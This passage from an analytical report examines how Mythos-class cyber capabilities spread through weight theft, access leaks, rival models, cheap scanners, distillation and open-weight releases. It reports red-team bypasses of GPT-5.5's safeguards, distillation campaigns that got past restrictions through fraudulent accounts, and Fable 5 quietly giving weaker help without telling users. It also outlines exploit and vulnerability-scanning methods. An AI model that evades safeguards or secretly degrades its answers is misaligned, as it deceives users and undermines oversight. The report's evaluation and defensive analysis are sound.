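The damage from a theft would also depend on whether the thief published the weights. After the LLaMA leak, anyone could get the model. A state that stole the weights of Mythos would probably keep them secret, since publishing them would arm its rivals and reveal the theft. Most attackers would then still have to wait for a comparable model, but the state could run its copy without monitoring or safeguards if it had the hardware.

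### How well developers protect weights

RAND, a US research institute, published the most widely used scale for model weight security in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The scale has five levels, which correspond to increasingly capable attackers.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who look for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal groups and most insiders |
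| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

The lower levels consist largely of good ordinary security. Higher levels require a developer to keep the weights on few machines, give few people access to them, and guard against tampering with hardware and supplies. The scale measures only how well the weights are protected, so a company can rate highly even if other data, such as salary records, is poorly guarded. This may be why the intruders at OpenAI and Anthropic got so far into ordinary business systems without reaching a model.

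Weights files are large, so developers can slow their theft by limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. Anthropic said it did this when it tightened its security in May 2025 for the release of Claude Opus 4. At 100 megabits per second, a thief could remove a one-terabyte weights file in about 22 hours. At one megabit per second, the theft would take about three months, which gives the developer much longer to notice. Anthropic did not claim that its 2025 measures would stop the most sophisticated state attackers or insiders.

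Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described the company's protections as insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against states using advanced methods. Anthropic did not believe that any leading developer had reached the necessary level of protection.

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level 3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that this claim came from two unnamed people and that Reuters could not verify it. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, said on the record that neither was fully at level 3. Her view and Anthropic's own admission both suggest that the reported placement is roughly right. Restricting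 Mythos therefore probably keeps the weights from most criminals, but may not keep them from a determined state.

Rosen told the Financial Times that moving up the scale would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access to the models, all of which could slow development. Isolation is also hard to combine with selling access, because hundreds of organisations cannot send requests to a machine with no outside connection. A developer could isolate its master copy, but the copies that answer requests would still need a network connection.

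Competition discourages spending on security. Infobae's article argues that companies in a race would always rather put an hour of engineering into the next model than into securing their sales software. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require the companies to do much more. Rosen adds that the companies would need the government's help, including classified assessments of the threats they face. Without that help, a developer may not know which attacks it has to withstand.

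### Why more users mean more risk

Lindner's argument about the number of users is stronger than his guess about China. He pointed out that a few dozen approved companies probably meant thousands of people with access, and said the leak "was bound to happen".

A simple model shows how quickly the risk can grow. If each of *n* organisations has the same chance *p* of a leak in any month, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak over *m* months is

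1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nm*)

If each organisation independently has a 0.1% chance of a leak each month, the chance of at least one leak over five months is 22% for 50 organisations and 63% for 200. These figures are illustrative, since they depend heavily on the monthly rate, which nobody has measured.

| Monthly chance per organisation | 50 organisations, five months | 200 organisations, five months |
|---|---|---|
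| 0.01% | 2% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 22% | 63% |
| 1% | 92% | Almost 100% |

Glasswing had about 50 members for its first two months and about 200 after the June expansion. At the middle rate, it would have had about a 50% chance of at least one leak in its first five months.

The result also depends on the assumption that leaks are independent. If one flaw in shared software would expose all 50 organisations at once, each would still have a 0.1% monthly chance of a leak, but the chance of any leak over five months would be only 0.5%, however many organisations joined. If no two leaks ever coincided, the separate chances would add up to 25%. Independence therefore gives a result near the top of the possible range for 50 organisations. At a given individual rate, shared weaknesses make a leak less likely but expose many organisations together when one happens.

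Real organisations share many weaknesses because they buy the same business software, as the October intrusion at Anthropic illustrates, and hire the same contractors. They also differ in how careful they are, so a few badly protected members could account for most of the risk. Adding a bank with a large security department is safer than adding a small utility without one, though the utility may need the model's help more.

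A constant monthly rate also leaves out changes in the risk over time. Curiosity about a new model is greatest when its developer announces it, and the forum group was using Mythos Preview that day. After a leak, the developer can close the route and check others like it, which lowers the risk for a while.

More fundamentally, counting approved organisations misses some of the places where a leak can start. The April leak came through an Anthropic supplier, and the two exposures in March came from Anthropic's own mistakes. These risks would have existed even if Glasswing had had no members. To reduce them, a developer has to look at its contractors and staff as well as its customers. In October, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room, according to Infobae.

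The calculation applies mainly to access leaks. An extra Glasswing member adds people who might share an account or lose control of one, but it does not add another holder of the weights. When Meta approved another researcher for LLaMA in 2023, it created another copy of the weights that could leak. A programme that hosts its model can therefore expand with much less risk of an irreversible leak, although it will probably have more access leaks, which are reversible.

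### Whether leaks make restriction pointless

The April incident embarrassed Anthropic, and some people saw it as evidence that restriction had failed. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) contrasted the group with CISA, the US agency that protects civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. If hobbyists can use a restricted model before a national cyber defence agency can, the restriction seems to have delayed the wrong people. Skilled attackers would presumably gain access at least as easily and would not show journalists what they had done.

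An access leak can help attackers even if it is small, visible and easy to close, as is usually argued. The April leak gave only a handful of unauthorised users the model, which does not defeat a restriction meant to delay most attackers, but defenders had no head start against those few. One skilled criminal with two weeks of access could have found and kept several exploits, which would still work after Anthropic closed the route.

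The claim that leaks are visible is much weaker. The public knows about this group because somebody told Bloomberg, and Anthropic learned of the contractors from an outside tip. Futurism raised the possibility that less scrupulous people had also used Mythos without Anthropic's knowledge. People who enjoy exploring new models are more likely to talk about their access than criminals or spies are, so the known cases probably make unauthorised users look more harmless than they are. A developer that hosts its model can detect misuse, but only if it monitors the part of the system where the misuse happens.

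Anthropic showed that it could close a leak, and in June it shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, Bloomberg Government reported. Meta could not shut off LLaMA after its weights leaked. The argument that restrictions are futile is therefore much stronger for weights than for access. A single public leak of the Mythos weights would let anyone able to run them use the model, while an access leak lets in a few people until somebody notices.

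The restriction remains a real obstacle for the opportunists in Commey's model, despite the leaks. A criminal without unusual skills or contacts probably could not have joined the group in April and has little chance of stealing weights protected at about level 3. A capable state has a better chance of doing either and could also train its own model. Better security at suppliers would make restriction more effective against the many attackers with limited means, but keeping out a state would require protection that, by Anthropic's own account, no leading developer yet has.

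## Reproduction by rivals, small models and distillation

Other people can acquire Mythos Preview's abilities without access to the model or its weights. A rival can train an equally capable model from scratch. A security team can use much weaker models to build a system that does part of the same job. A developer can also use distillation, training its own model on a stronger model's answers.

Each route to reproducing a capability requires different evidence. To show that a rival has caught up, testers must run both models on the same tasks, which must be hard enough that neither scores close to the maximum. To test a system of small models, they must have it search a large body of code without hints, and give its false alarms as much weight as its hits. Distillation leaves traces in the stronger model's usage records, but these show only that somebody collected answers. To measure how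 much the answers helped, someone would have to train the same model with and without them.

### A rival model after 16 days

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying ChatGPT users on 23 April 2026, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and opened it to software developers the next day, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). An outside group, SecureBio, began testing pre-release versions on 2 April, five days before Anthropic's announcement, according to OpenAI's system card. OpenAI had therefore already trained the model and did not build it in response to Mythos Preview, so restricting Mythos Preview could not have slowed OpenAI down.

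Several testers ran both models on the same tasks. The figures below come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a security firm that tests models for several developers. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the latest results on the two simulated networks.

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 32-step attack on a company network | 6 of 10 runs (3 of 10 for an earlier version) | 3 of 10 runs (1 of 10 before release) |
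| Attack on an industrial control network | 3 of 10 runs | No success |
| Expert-level hacking puzzles, one attempt each | 73% | 67% |
| Irregular's long attack scenarios | 29% | 26% |

GPT-5.5 is close to Mythos Preview on these tests, but ten runs on the company network are too few to measure a gap. If the two models were equally good at attacking it, a difference at least as large as 6 successes against 3 would still appear by chance about 37% of the time. The puzzles are too easy to separate the models, since both solve most of them. The lead in exploit writing that Epoch AI measured for Mythos Preview appears on newer, harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

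OpenAI's testing also suggests that GPT-5.5 is weaker at writing exploits. The company had the model search widely used, well-defended software, including browsers, for days at a time. It found credible memory flaws and sometimes gained partial control of a program, but it never produced a complete working exploit. According to OpenAI, the model searched widely enough but was poor at choosing which leads to pursue further and at working out how to turn a crash into something an attacker could use.

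So GPT-5.5 roughly equalled Mythos Preview at moving through a weakly defended network, and did not equal it at breaking into hardened software.

The comparison leaves out GPT-5.5's safeguards. Before release, AISI tested a version that refused fewer cyber requests than the one ordinary users get, which OpenAI trained to refuse clearly harmful requests. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second model checks them and blocks dangerous answers. For most users, this system also blocks large-scale automated searches for security flaws and attempts to chain several exploits. Security professionals whom OpenAI has vetted get fewer refusals when they look for flaws or analyse malware, but OpenAI still blocks requests to steal credentials or hide an intrusion.

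AISI's experts took six hours to find a technique that got past the safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI gave them. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI couldn't check whether the final ones worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration error. OpenAI says the final safeguards blocked every serious bypass that other outside testers had found and confirmed.

An attacker who wanted GPT-5.5's full ability in April therefore had to defeat these safeguards or pass OpenAI's vetting. After 16 days, two companies controlled access to the capability instead of one, a much smaller change than a public release of weights would have been. But Anthropic could not control how strict OpenAI would be. Once several developers host comparable models, an attacker will choose the one with the weakest safeguards.

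### Small models that already exist

Within two days of Anthropic's announcement, the start-up AISLE published a test suggesting that small, cheap models could already do much of Mythos Preview's analysis. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort extracted the code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to other models.

Anthropic's most prominent example was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used on many servers. The flawed function copies part of an incoming message into a fixed space in memory without checking that it fits, so an attacker can send an oversized message to overwrite the neighbouring memory and take control of the machine. All eight models that Fort tested found the flaw in a single query. The smallest uses 3.6 billion of its roughly 20 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

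But Fort had given the models the vulnerable function and told them that its input came from the network. The core of FreeBSD contains about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code, and someone searching it for vulnerabilities doesn't know in advance which function to look at. Finding that function is a large part of the work, and the models in this test didn't have to do it.

A test with only vulnerable code also can't detect a model that calls everything vulnerable. After an outsider raised this point, Fort gave six of the models the repaired function, three times each. All six had found the flaw in every run on the vulnerable code. On the repaired code, only GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was right every time. Three models still reported a flaw in all three runs.

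A false alarm rate that seems tolerable for one function is too high for searching a whole codebase. If a model wrongly flagged one file in ten, it would raise about 3,500 false alarms across 35,000 files, and somebody would have to check them to find a handful of real flaws.

The models did worse on the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, which is subtler. Only GPT-OSS-120b worked out the whole chain of errors, and a model that had assessed the FreeBSD flaw perfectly rated the OpenBSD code robust. But GPT-OSS-120b failed a simple exercise that a smaller model passed. Fort calls this pattern "jagged" because no model is best at every security task and a larger model isn't always better.

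Writing an exploit is a further step after recognising a flaw. Fort told the models which of FreeBSD's protections were missing, and they sketched sensible ways to attack it. He then told them that the attack code was more than three times too long for the available space, a problem Mythos Preview had solved by splitting the code across 15 separate messages. None of the small models suggested this. Some proposed other methods that looked plausible, but nobody ran them. Fort writes that his experiments do not show open models discovering the flaw and building a working attack by themselves.

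### Searching whole codebases

AISLE soon tested whether small models could search without being told where to look. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that sends every file in a codebase through three stages. A cheap model summarises what the file does and where outside data enters it. A second query uses that summary to look for flaws. Further queries challenge each suspected flaw, and the model can search the rest of the code for evidence.

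Fort ran the scanner on all 35,000 FreeBSD files for ten hours, using OpenAI's smallest hosted model, GPT-5.4-nano. Hundreds of suspected flaws remained after the last stage. With the help of AI coding assistants, he reviewed the 30 to 40 that the system ranked highest, and several were real. The FreeBSD maintainer for the affected code confirmed one and prepared a fix, and the security team began investigating a memory error about 26 years old, whose severity was still uncertain. All of AISLE's scans and tests that weekend cost under $100 in model fees.

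This is good evidence that cheap models can find unknown flaws in a large, well-maintained codebase, but weaker evidence that they can replace Mythos Preview. Fort tested the scanner on Anthropic's FreeBSD flaw by running it only on the file that contained the flaw. Six models found it in between one and three of their three attempts. He did not report where the flaw would have ranked among the hundreds of findings from a full scan. The scanner also reliably detected only a handful of the 15 flaws that AISLE's more elaborate system had earlier found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

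In *System Over Model, Tested*, a security researcher who writes as clearbluejar repeated part of the work with two open-weight models that fit on a single consumer graphics card. The researcher ran AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the one with the known flaw, and the scanner did not report the flaw with either model. Google's Gemma 4 31B cited a length check that the code did not contain. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b described the flaw correctly in one of three reviews but gave uncertain answers in the other two, so the scanner discarded the finding.

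Both misses were partly bad luck. When clearbluejar repeated the scan on the single file, Gemma found the flaw in all 17 further runs, and GPT-OSS-20b kept it in 11 of 14 reviews. False alarms were a more persistent problem. Gemma's scan of the 50 files had produced 30 findings, and only one was a real defect, unrelated to the flaw Anthropic had reported.

clearbluejar then added a stage that asks whether an attacker could actually reach each suspected flaw. It cut Gemma's 30 findings to 5, and when clearbluejar fed in the known flaw separately, the new stage kept it in all five trials. That is encouraging, but clearbluejar designed the stage after seeing these false alarms and has not shown that it works equally well on other code. The whole experiment cost about $12.

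AISLE sells a system that finds and repairs flaws using models from several companies, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that the system matters more than the model. Similarly, clearbluejar teaches a paid course on building such systems. But both published their code and the models' output, so others can repeat the tests, and clearbluejar reported failures as well as successes.

The experiments weaken the case for restricting a model merely because it can find flaws, since a patient attacker could already have found some of those flaws with a cheap model and enough checking. The experiments hardly affect the case for restricting automatic exploit writing, because none of these systems produced a working attack on the FreeBSD flaw.

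### How distillation works

Distillation trains a weaker model, called the student, on the answers of a stronger one, called the teacher. The student's developer chooses a skill to copy, such as programming, and writes many thousands of tasks that require it. The developer sends these tasks to the teacher and collects the answers, ideally with the reasoning that led to them. After discarding poor answers, the developer trains the student to produce the rest.

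In the simplest version, the student adjusts its weights θ to reduce

*L*(θ) = − Σ log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y<sub>t</sub>* | *x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y<sub>t−1</sub>*)

Here *x* is the task, *y<sub>t</sub>* is token number *t* of the teacher's answer, and *p*<sub>θ</sub> is the probability the student assigns to that token, given the task and the preceding tokens. The sum runs over all tokens in all the collected answers, and it gets smaller as the student assigns them higher probability. The student is trained only on the teacher's answers, without access to its weights.

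The teacher model can also write practice tasks for the student model or grade its attempts, so that the student learns by trial and error. In a letter of 12 February 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that Chinese firms now combine several such steps, including large-scale data cleaning and training on preferences.

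A student model learns mainly the skills that appear in the teacher's answers, so it gets no examples of a rare skill if nobody asks the teacher about it or the teacher refuses to demonstrate it. A small student may also lack the capacity to imitate a complex skill. Long tasks are especially hard to copy, because once the student makes a mistake the teacher never made, it is in a situation its training examples did not cover. The student does not automatically inherit the teacher's safeguards, so it may be easier to misuse at the same level of ability.

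A developer without access to Mythos Preview cannot collect enough of its answers to train on. It can distill public models, but they either lack Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits or have safeguards against using it. Distillation could still help the developer build a good general programming model, which it could then train on exploits itself, but this would be slower and more expensive than copying the exploit skill directly.

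### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the firms went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

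In June, Anthropic accused the Chinese technology company Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign it had seen. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarises an article in The Hacker News, reports that by September Anthropic had named seven Chinese developers and attributed 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation. The operation targeted the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, both publicly available models.

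The last column below converts the alleged exchanges into text, on the assumption that each contained 1,000 tokens.

| Accused firm | Alleged exchanges | Main targets | Approximate text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers | 0.15 billion tokens |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, programming | 3.4 billion tokens |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming, tool use | 13 billion tokens |
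| Alibaba | 151 million | Step-by-step reasoning | 151 billion tokens |

Developers usually train a leading model on many trillions of tokens, so even the Alibaba figure is a small share of that total. A firm distilling on this scale would be refining a model it had largely trained on its own. But a small amount of carefully chosen data can greatly improve a particular skill, so the number of exchanges alone is not enough to judge how much a firm gained.

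OpenAI made similar complaints, accusing DeepSeek in a February letter of trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work and accusing Moonshot on 30 September of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). US agencies, including the National Security Agency, had accused six Chinese firms of distillation in an advisory on 8 September. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), these disclosures do not measure how much distillation has contributed to China's AI industry.

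The accused firms have said little in reply. Liu (2026) asked the three firms named in February for comment but printed no answer in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*. The article also noted that DeepSeek had not publicly addressed OpenAI's allegations. Alibaba did not respond to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times before the paper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). That article quoted Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said distillation is a common technique and that Anthropic wanted to hold back Chinese competitors.

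Tian is right that distillation is common. Anthropic calls it legitimate for developers to distill their own models, but objects to competitors who break its terms of service to obtain the data. He does not answer the claim about fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says it identified the firms from internet addresses, account details and, in some cases, information from other companies. Outsiders cannot inspect those records, but the government advisory and OpenAI's separate complaints make it unlikely that Anthropic invented the campaigns.

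Anthropic's claim about the effect of this copying is less well supported. The company argues that the rapid progress of Chinese developers depends "in significant part" on American models, and that this strengthens the case for limiting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy it has long supported. It has not published a comparison of any Chinese model with and without the copied data. In its June letter, Anthropic also said distillation would help China reach the capabilities of Mythos Preview sooner. That may be true, but its evidence concerns copying from weaker public models.

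### Fable 5's measures against copying

Anthropic built some protection against distillation into Claude Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos-class model. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that when a classifier flags a request as likely distillation, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Someone trying to copy Fable 5 would therefore get only Opus 4.8's answers to flagged requests.

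Fable 5's cyber classifiers also make copying harder. They send most cyber requests to Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's cyber tests. To collect examples of Mythos-level exploits from Fable 5, a competitor would have to get past the classifiers repeatedly, however many accounts it opened.

Anthropic initially hid another measure from users. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, pointed to a statement in the system card that Fable 5 would give less effective help with building large language models, such as designing their training systems. On 11 June, two days after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said that users would now see when the model switched to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's statement concerned help with developing models, which is different from copying answers, although WinBuzzer (2026) described the measure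 as one against distillation.

The dispute illustrates a problem with any defence of this kind. If the switch is visible, copiers can see that Anthropic has detected them and change their questions or move to new accounts. Hiding it could leave them with poor training data, but it also misleads honest researchers, who cannot tell whether a weak answer reflects the model's real ability.

### Falling costs

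Reproducing a model's capabilities gets cheaper even if nobody copies its answers, because hardware and training methods keep improving. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown call the resulting spread of a capability to developers with smaller budgets the access effect. The same improvements let every developer achieve more with its existing budget, which the paper calls the performance effect. Large investors can therefore still reach new capabilities first while older capabilities spread.

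If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, the number of months until the cost falls by a factor of *k* is

*T* = 12 × ln *k* / ln *g*

| Yearly efficiency gain | Cost falls tenfold | Cost falls a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 50 months |
| 6 times | 15 months | 31 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 13 months |

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion to train a model with a dangerous new capability. If the effective computing that a dollar buys triples each year, a developer with $100 million could train an equivalent model after 25 months. By then, another $1 billion would buy the original developer ten times as much effective computing as the first did, so the ratio between the two developers would be unchanged. If the richer developer also increased its budget, it would move further ahead.

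These efficiency rates are other researchers' estimates, which vary widely. The threefold rate comes from Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, who estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of language performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. Their 95% interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly gains of about 1.8 to 5.3 times. Epoch AI researchers later combined results from many benchmarks and estimated a yearly gain of about sixfold.

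The sixtyfold rate is the top of the 16- to 60-fold range Aaron Scher proposed in 2025, based on how little computing later models needed to match earlier ones. He warned that his quick analysis might contain major mistakes. Part of the difference may come from distillation, since a developer that trains on a leading model's answers needs less computing of its own. All these estimates concern general ability, and the computing needed to reproduce skill at exploits may fall faster or slower.

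A rival with as much money and computing capacity as the leader does not need to wait for costs to fall, as GPT-5.5 shows. Falling costs matter most for smaller companies, poorer states and, eventually, criminal groups. By the time they can train a model at the level of Mythos Preview, the leaders may have much better ones. Those models will help defenders who use them to repair their software, but a hospital whose software still has an old flaw will be as exposed to the older capability as it was in 2026.

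## Open-weight releases and how far they lag

Cheaper training helps only organisations that can train a large model. An open-weight release lets everyone else download the finished model, including criminal groups that could never pay for a training run, as well as hospitals, universities and volunteer programmers. If a developer restricts access to a closed model, how long its capability stays scarce therefore depends largely on how soon another developer publishes the weights of a model that matches it.

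### Why nobody can undo a release

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, publishes its GLM models under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute them. Each download is a complete working model, so the copies would still run if Z.ai deleted its own files, and nobody keeps a list of who has them. If Z.ai later released a safer version, people could keep using the old one.

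AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that developers permanently lose control of a model when they release its weights. Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards trained into them.

A developer that hosts its model can withdraw it, as Anthropic did in June, but one that publishes weights cannot take them back, and it has to decide using the evidence available at release. Waiting too long delays users' access to a useful tool by some months, whereas the effects of publishing too early last as long as the model is worth running.

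Although the copies are permanent, the danger from them can shrink. Once a software maker has fixed a flaw and users have installed the fix, a model can no longer use that flaw to attack them. But old equipment that nobody updates stays exposed, and cheaper hardware will let more people run the same weights.

### How testers measure the lag

To measure a lag, testers run an open-weight model and several older closed models on the same tasks. They find the closed model whose results it matches, then count the months between the two releases:

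*L* = *t*<sub>open</sub> − *t*<sub>match</sub>

Here *t*<sub>open</sub> is the release date of the open-weight model and *t*<sub>match</sub> is the release date of the first closed model that performed as well.

AISI used two sets of tests. One has 70 short tasks, each needing a particular skill such as taking apart a program or attacking a website. A technically minded non-expert could do the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 need about ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts per task. The other set consists of simulated networks, including the 32-step company network on which AISI had tested Mythos Preview, with the same limits on runs and tokens.

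AISI mainly tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. On the short tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models from four months earlier. On the company network it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured internally for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

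The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached a similar result by a different method. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) combines results from several benchmarks into one rating, using a statistical technique from educational testing called item response theory. The technique estimates both how able each model is and how hard each task is, so testers can compare models that did not all take the same tests. In its simplest form, a model of ability *a* solves a task of difficulty *d* with probability

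*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*d* − *a*)/400))

On this scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. A model that solves a task half the time would solve it 64% of the time if it gained 100 points, and 91% if it gained 400. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 on par with Opus 4.6 in cyber ability, which gives a lag of four months. In general ability, GLM-5.2 was on par with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months.

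| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, company network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, combined cyber rating | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, general ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
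| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, company network | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. Losing track may be easier to fix with better software around the model. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so its figures probably overstate the lag slightly.

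### What a lag in months leaves out

A shorter lag does not have to mean a smaller difference in ability. If closed models improve at *r* points a month, an open-weight model that trails by *L* months is behind by

*D* = *r* × *L*

The midpoints of AISI's two ranges for the lag are 8 months and 5.5 months. If closed models gained 10 points a month in 2025 and 20 points a month in 2026, the gap would have grown from 80 points to 110 while the lag fell by almost a third. These rates are invented, but AISI did observe rapid progress in closed models over this period. Defenders can use the lag to estimate how long they have, and the gap to estimate how much worse attacks will become when it closes.

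A past lag also cannot be used to predict how fast open-weight models will match a sudden jump in capability. GLM-5.2 had caught up with February's models, but in April Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances AISI had ever measured. AISI warned that its figures did not show whether open-weight models would match those advances after a similar lag.

In June, GLM-5.2 still scored well below Mythos Preview in CAISI's results. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs website code, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points and Mythos Preview earned 57%. On a set of difficult hacking puzzles, the scores were 39% and 66%. Some coverage nevertheless described the two models as equals. SecureWorld's *Alert* cited tests by the security firm Semgrep in which GLM-5.2 performed roughly as well as Mythos at detecting vulnerabilities.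 These results can both be right, because Semgrep tested how well the models find flaws, while ExploitBench measures how well they exploit them.

CAISI turned off the outer safeguards of Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 to measure their full ability. That is the right comparison for asking how far Chinese developers are behind American ones, but it is less useful for judging what an attacker gains, because an attacker without approval cannot use those versions. He has to choose between a public model that may block him and an open-weight model that he controls. Even if the open-weight model trails the leaders by four months, it may be the best tool available to him for writing exploits.

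### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the two models share a base and that "every gain comes from post-training", the stage in which a developer teaches an already trained model particular skills. GLM-5.3's post-training included practice on cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

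GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another organisation with enough computing power and suitable practice tasks could have trained them further in the same way. Testing any open-weight model as published therefore shows only the minimum capability that people may later get from its weights.

Reports differ on GLM-5.3's size. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* puts the shared base model at about 700 billion parameters, while *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* puts GLM-5.3 itself at 320 billion. The larger figure fits better with Z.ai's statement about the shared base, since SecureWorld lists GLM-5.2 at 744 billion.

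Z.ai first opened the model to selected security partners and held the weights back for two weeks of safety evaluation. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the plan echoed Project Glasswing. They quoted Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, who believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.ai also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks.

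Two weeks after the announcement was 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* confirms that Z.ai released the weights after the two-week evaluation, so the longer estimate of the defenders' head start was accurate to within a few days. The interval was about 185 days if counted from Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos Preview.

The delay gave the security partners 14 days before everyone else got the model, far fewer than the 90 that maintainers usually have to repair a flaw. It could not do what Glasswing's restriction did. After 28 August, the refusals trained into the weights were the only safeguard included in every download.

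Z.ai's own scores placed GLM-5.3 close to the leading American models. Axios reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Those two were the only models in Z.ai's comparison that beat it on ExploitBench. The comparison with Fable 5 may be unreliable because the public version passes most cyber requests to the older Opus 4.8. If Z.ai tested that version with its safeguards on, the scores would partly reflect how often Anthropic's classifiers intervened.

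### Anthropic's tests

On 29 September, Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, in which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Glasswing had been preparing defenders for such models. In June, Anthropic had predicted that many other developers would have them within 6 to 12 months, but one developer published the weights of such a model in under three months.

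The main evidence comes from ExploitBench. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%). If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 3 percentage points in GLM-5.3's favour to 6 points in Mythos Preview's, so the test does not establish that either model is better. The true uncertainty is larger because the 410 attempts covered only 41 flaws, and a model that can exploit a flaw once will often manage it again.

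On Anthropic's harder internal benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 randomly chosen tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did so in none. Four successes are too few to estimate a reliable success rate, but they show an ability that the earlier models had not shown on this test.

Researchers also worked with GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. In one session it found several in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on the computer of someone who visited a malicious page. It also found exploitable flaws in the software that runs wireless and graphics hardware. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined two known flaws into a working Chrome exploit with 20 minutes of human attention. These cases are stronger evidence of practical use than the benchmark, but they do not show how often such sessions succeed or how much the researchers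 contributed.

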